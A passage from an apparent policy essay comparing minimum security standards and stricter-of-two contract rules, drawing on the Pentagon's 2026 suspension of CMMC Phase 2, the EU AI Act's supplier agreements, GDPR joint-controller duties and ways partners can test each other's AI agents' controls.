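In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, but other figures are much higher. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) reports the Small Business Administration's claim that the costs affect more than 100,000 small businesses and approach $600,000 for an individual company. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that at a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026, Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, said it had been quoted just under $200,000 (about $40,000 per employee).

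The department's estimate covers only the assessment, while Lattie's quote includes preparation and any repairs needed to pass. Companies holding CUI have had to meet the 110 requirements since 2016, with or without a certificate, so a large repair bill suggests that a company's earlier compliance was incomplete. Small companies may still struggle to pay that bill, and preparing evidence for an assessor costs money even when the controls work.

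There were also too few assessors. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) puts the number of contractors that need level 2 certification at about 80,000. Host counted 103 authorised assessment organisations in May 2026. If these organisations shared the work equally over three years, each would have to complete about 260 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day.

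GAO found that the department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage. Officials replied that senior leaders could waive the assessments. GAO objected that waivers would leave the shortage in place and that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the assessments. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems.

### Small suppliers object, and the department suspends the checks

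Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, and GAO warned that some might stop working for it because of the cost. At the November hearing, Allison Giddens, co-owner of the manufacturer Win-Tech, described the possible effects further down the supply chain. Specialist suppliers such as heat treaters need technical information to do their work, and she said that engineering drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted". Manufacturers may lose suppliers that cannot meet the security requirements.

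Witnesses also complained that the government marks information as CUI inconsistently, so a company may have to secure a whole package of documents when only a small part needs protection. Giddens wanted agencies to mark information accurately at the source, and to give subcontractors a direct way to ask the government about a marking and get an answer by a deadline. Lattie wanted the programme to "aim the bar at the information that matters" without weakening security.

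By then the department had gone further than fixing the markings and, on 13 July 2026, had suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, which from 10 November would have made outside assessments a general condition of contracts involving defence-related CUI. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" and says the programme was forcing innovative companies out of defence work, but does not say how many had left. The department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) adds that there were not enough assessors to meet the November deadline.

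Byte Back (2026) reports that a second memo told officials to remove level 2 outside assessments and level 3 government assessments from invitations to bid and existing contracts. Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) noted that Phase 1 had allowed officials to require an outside assessment case by case, and that the July announcement left unclear whether they still could. A further memo on 3 September directed contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments.

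The department responded to the charge that it was weakening security by saying that the requirements had not changed. Suppliers must still meet the 110 requirements for CUI, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, assess themselves and affirm their compliance each year. The department also said it would carry out some assessments of its own. It already offers small companies free help, including a training and advice programme with 21,535 participants in July 2025. A pilot that lets small companies work in a secure cloud environment, much as two witnesses at the hearing proposed, had only 75 participants.

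SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked contractors about reform, and that over half supported the pause. Contractors who would have had to pay for assessments had an obvious reason to support it. The Cyber AB, whose role depends on the assessments, defended them in its response but supported removing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations.

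A task force then outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October. Lattie told the November hearing that the task force, too, saw clearer marking of CUI as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Phase 2 was still on hold then, so Phase 1, with its self-assessments, remains in force in December 2026.

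The prime contractor and the machine shop could not have agreed to drop the outside assessment. The department dropped it for fear of losing a supplier, much as the retailer might accept level 1 from the delivery firm. A minimum standard moves the decision from the partners to whoever sets the standard, who may also want the deal to go ahead. As in Davies and Vadlamannati's study of labour standards, enforcement weakened while the written standard stayed the same.

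### Whether prime contractors kept the stricter check

The suspension is a rough test of what partners do when part of a minimum standard is no longer mandatory, since a prime contractor can still require an outside assessment in its own contracts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of companies by Redspin, a firm that assesses contractors. Among prime contractors, 23.3% said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors and 39.5% were still deciding. The remaining 37% or so had apparently decided to keep them. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said their primes had paused the requirements, but 76.6% had heard nothing from their primes about the pause.

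This is mild evidence against a quick move to the weaker standard. Redspin earns money from assessments, so it has an interest in finding that demand has survived, and companies that value assessments may have been more likely to answer. The survey also came soon after the suspension, when many prime contractors had already written the requirement into their plans. A second survey, taken after prime contractors have signed a year of new contracts, would be better evidence.

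### Written terms under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include AI used for credit scoring or hiring and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The *provider* of such a system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring agent that calls another company's agent to check applicants' incomes. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the bank and that company to have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the bank needs to meet its own duties. A company that offers a tool to the public under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

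This floor is unusual because it obliges the partners to write down certain terms but does not set a security level for the income-checking agent. Much of the pressure comes from the bank's duties. If the bank must show that its system is accurate and secure, and cannot do so without the supplier's test results, it has a legal reason to insist on them.

The agreement is not compulsory yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review. The duties most relevant to joint AI systems now start at different times:

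| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| GDPR duties for joint controllers, processors and sub-processors | In force since May 2018 |
| Developers of general-purpose models give technical information to companies that build on them | In force since August 2025 |
| Providers make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, including the written agreement with suppliers | 2 December 2027 |
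| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, the Act will fit joint systems imperfectly. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that many agents fall outside the high-risk categories and face few requirements. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably be one of them. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 treat linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Nugteren argues that this stops a provider from escaping the rules by dividing a system into modules, but does not cover risks from interactions between separately controlled agents when no single configuration serves a high-risk purpose.

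The Act also mostly relies on each provider to assess its own system. Nugteren cites an experiment in which researchers combined two older language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together the models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. Two agents could therefore each meet a minimum standard and still be unsafe in combination. Providers of high-risk systems will have to analyse how their systems interact with others, but they have no mechanism for sharing their findings with one another.

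### Shared responsibility for personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many joint AI systems. It divides companies into *controllers*, which decide why and how to use personal data, and *processors*, which handle the data on a controller's behalf.

Suppose the retailer and the delivery firm operate in the EU. If they decide together why and how their agents use customers' records, they are joint controllers. Article 26 of the GDPR requires them to agree who is responsible for what, including who answers customers' requests, and to make the essence of the arrangement available to customers. The arrangement cannot take away a customer's rights. Even if it makes the retailer responsible for requests, a customer can still send one to the delivery firm.

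If the retailer alone makes those decisions, the delivery firm is its processor. Article 28 requires a contract that limits the firm to the retailer's instructions, makes it secure the data and lets the retailer audit it. The firm needs the retailer's authorisation before passing the records to a *sub-processor*, such as the mapping company that plans its routes. It must impose the same data-protection obligations on the mapping company, and it remains liable to the retailer if the mapping company fails to meet them. These rules cover a case that Microsoft's ADR 0008 leaves open, in which the delivery firm's own agent passes the retailer's data to a third company.

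CMMC's flow-down gives the machine shop a list of 110 requirements, whereas the GDPR's passes on the duties in the retailer's contract. The GDPR's general security duty is to take measures "appropriate to the risk", considering the cost and the available technology. This wording can keep up with new technology without an amendment, but the companies may not know whether their measures were good enough until a regulator or a court decides.

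The GDPR's compensation rules could also change what the partners want. Under Article 82, a customer harmed by a breach of the regulation can claim the full loss from any company responsible for it, and that company can then recover the others' shares. A company involved in the processing is exempt from liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for what caused the harm, which helps a customer who cannot tell which company leaked the data.

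In the invented case, if the companies had to pay for all their customers' expected losses, their combined gain would be $0.58m at level 2 and $0.64m at level 3. Together they would then do better at level 3, whereas without liability they preferred level 2. The retailer would still have to pay the delivery firm to accept level 3. In practice the effect should be weaker, because many customers never claim, and a data leak leads to compensation only if a company has broken the GDPR.

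### Combining a floor with the stricter-of-two rule

Under a stricter-of-two rule, the shared standard depends on the partners' own policies, so they can lower it by weakening those policies, as the retailer's rivals did to win the delivery firm. A floor adds a minimum standard that the partners cannot change. If the partners' policies are at levels a and b and the floor is f, the shared level is max(a, b, f), the strictest of the three.

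The table shows the results with a floor at level 2. The fourth column assumes that partners without a stricter-of-two rule settle on the weaker policy whenever the floor allows it.

| Retailer's policy | Delivery firm's policy | Stricter-of-two rule only | Floor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The floor changes the result in the last row, where both policies are weak. In the first two rows, the stricter-of-two rule keeps protections that the floor does not require.

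The effect of a minimum standard depends on its level. A minimum at level 1 would change nothing. At level 2, it would rule out the harmful deal at level 1 and still give the delivery firm a small gain. At level 3, the firm would lose money and leave unless the retailer paid it, and the Department of War says it wants to prevent this kind of departure.

A required minimum can also go out of date. CMMC still uses the 2020 version of the NIST standard, which NIST revised in May 2024. GAO reports that once the department adopts a newer version, the accreditation and training bodies could need up to a year to update their training and examinations. In the meantime, a customer that has already moved to the newer version can add the newer requirements through a stricter-of-two clause.

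Companies can write the combined rule into a contract one control at a time. For example, the manufacturer and the supplier in the hardware purchase might keep records for the longest of the manufacturer's period, the supplier's period and any period the law requires. For personal data, they would also have to check any legal limit on keeping it. Each company could grant exceptions to its own rule, as in Microsoft's pull request 343, but neither could grant an exception to the law, so an exception could lower the shared policy only as far as the legal minimum.

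### Checking that the controls work

A company can falsely report that it meets a requirement, whether that requirement comes from a minimum standard or a stricter-of-two rule. It can also fail to meet one by mistake. Both parties to Irregular's tests wanted no internet access, but the connection was open.

An outside assessment every three years is one answer, but it can be expensive for a small partner. At the top of the department's 2021 estimates, it would cost about $39,000 a year, roughly half of what the delivery firm gains at level 2. The retailer could easily pay for it. An assessment also covers a company's systems only as they are on the day the assessor visits. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, has said that CMMC should rely less on such snapshots. This limitation matters more for AI agents, since a company might change an agent's model, tools or permissions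 many times before the next visit.

Partners can test some controls much more often. The manufacturer could send the supplier's agent a harmless test order for $30,000 and see whether it waits for a person's approval. The manufacturer could also ask for a record from ten months ago to check that the supplier still has it. These tests are easy to run, but they cover only controls whose effects a partner can see from outside. To find out whether the supplier's staff read an order before approving it, someone would have to look at the supplier's records.

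Records have limits too. Nugteren recommends logs detailed enough to reconstruct how agents interacted, and identifiers showing which agents took part. But she also cites research in which an advanced AI system, given logs of failed tasks, identified the responsible agent only 53.5% of the time and the faulty step 14.2% of the time. Partners would therefore learn more from a test that catches a broken control early than from logs examined after an incident.

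In July the department asked contractors whether self-assessments improve security in practice, one of seven questions listed by Holland & Knight (2026). Its current policy depends heavily on the answer, and contractors' opinions are weak evidence. The department could instead choose some of its remaining government-led assessments at random and compare its assessors' findings with what each company had declared.
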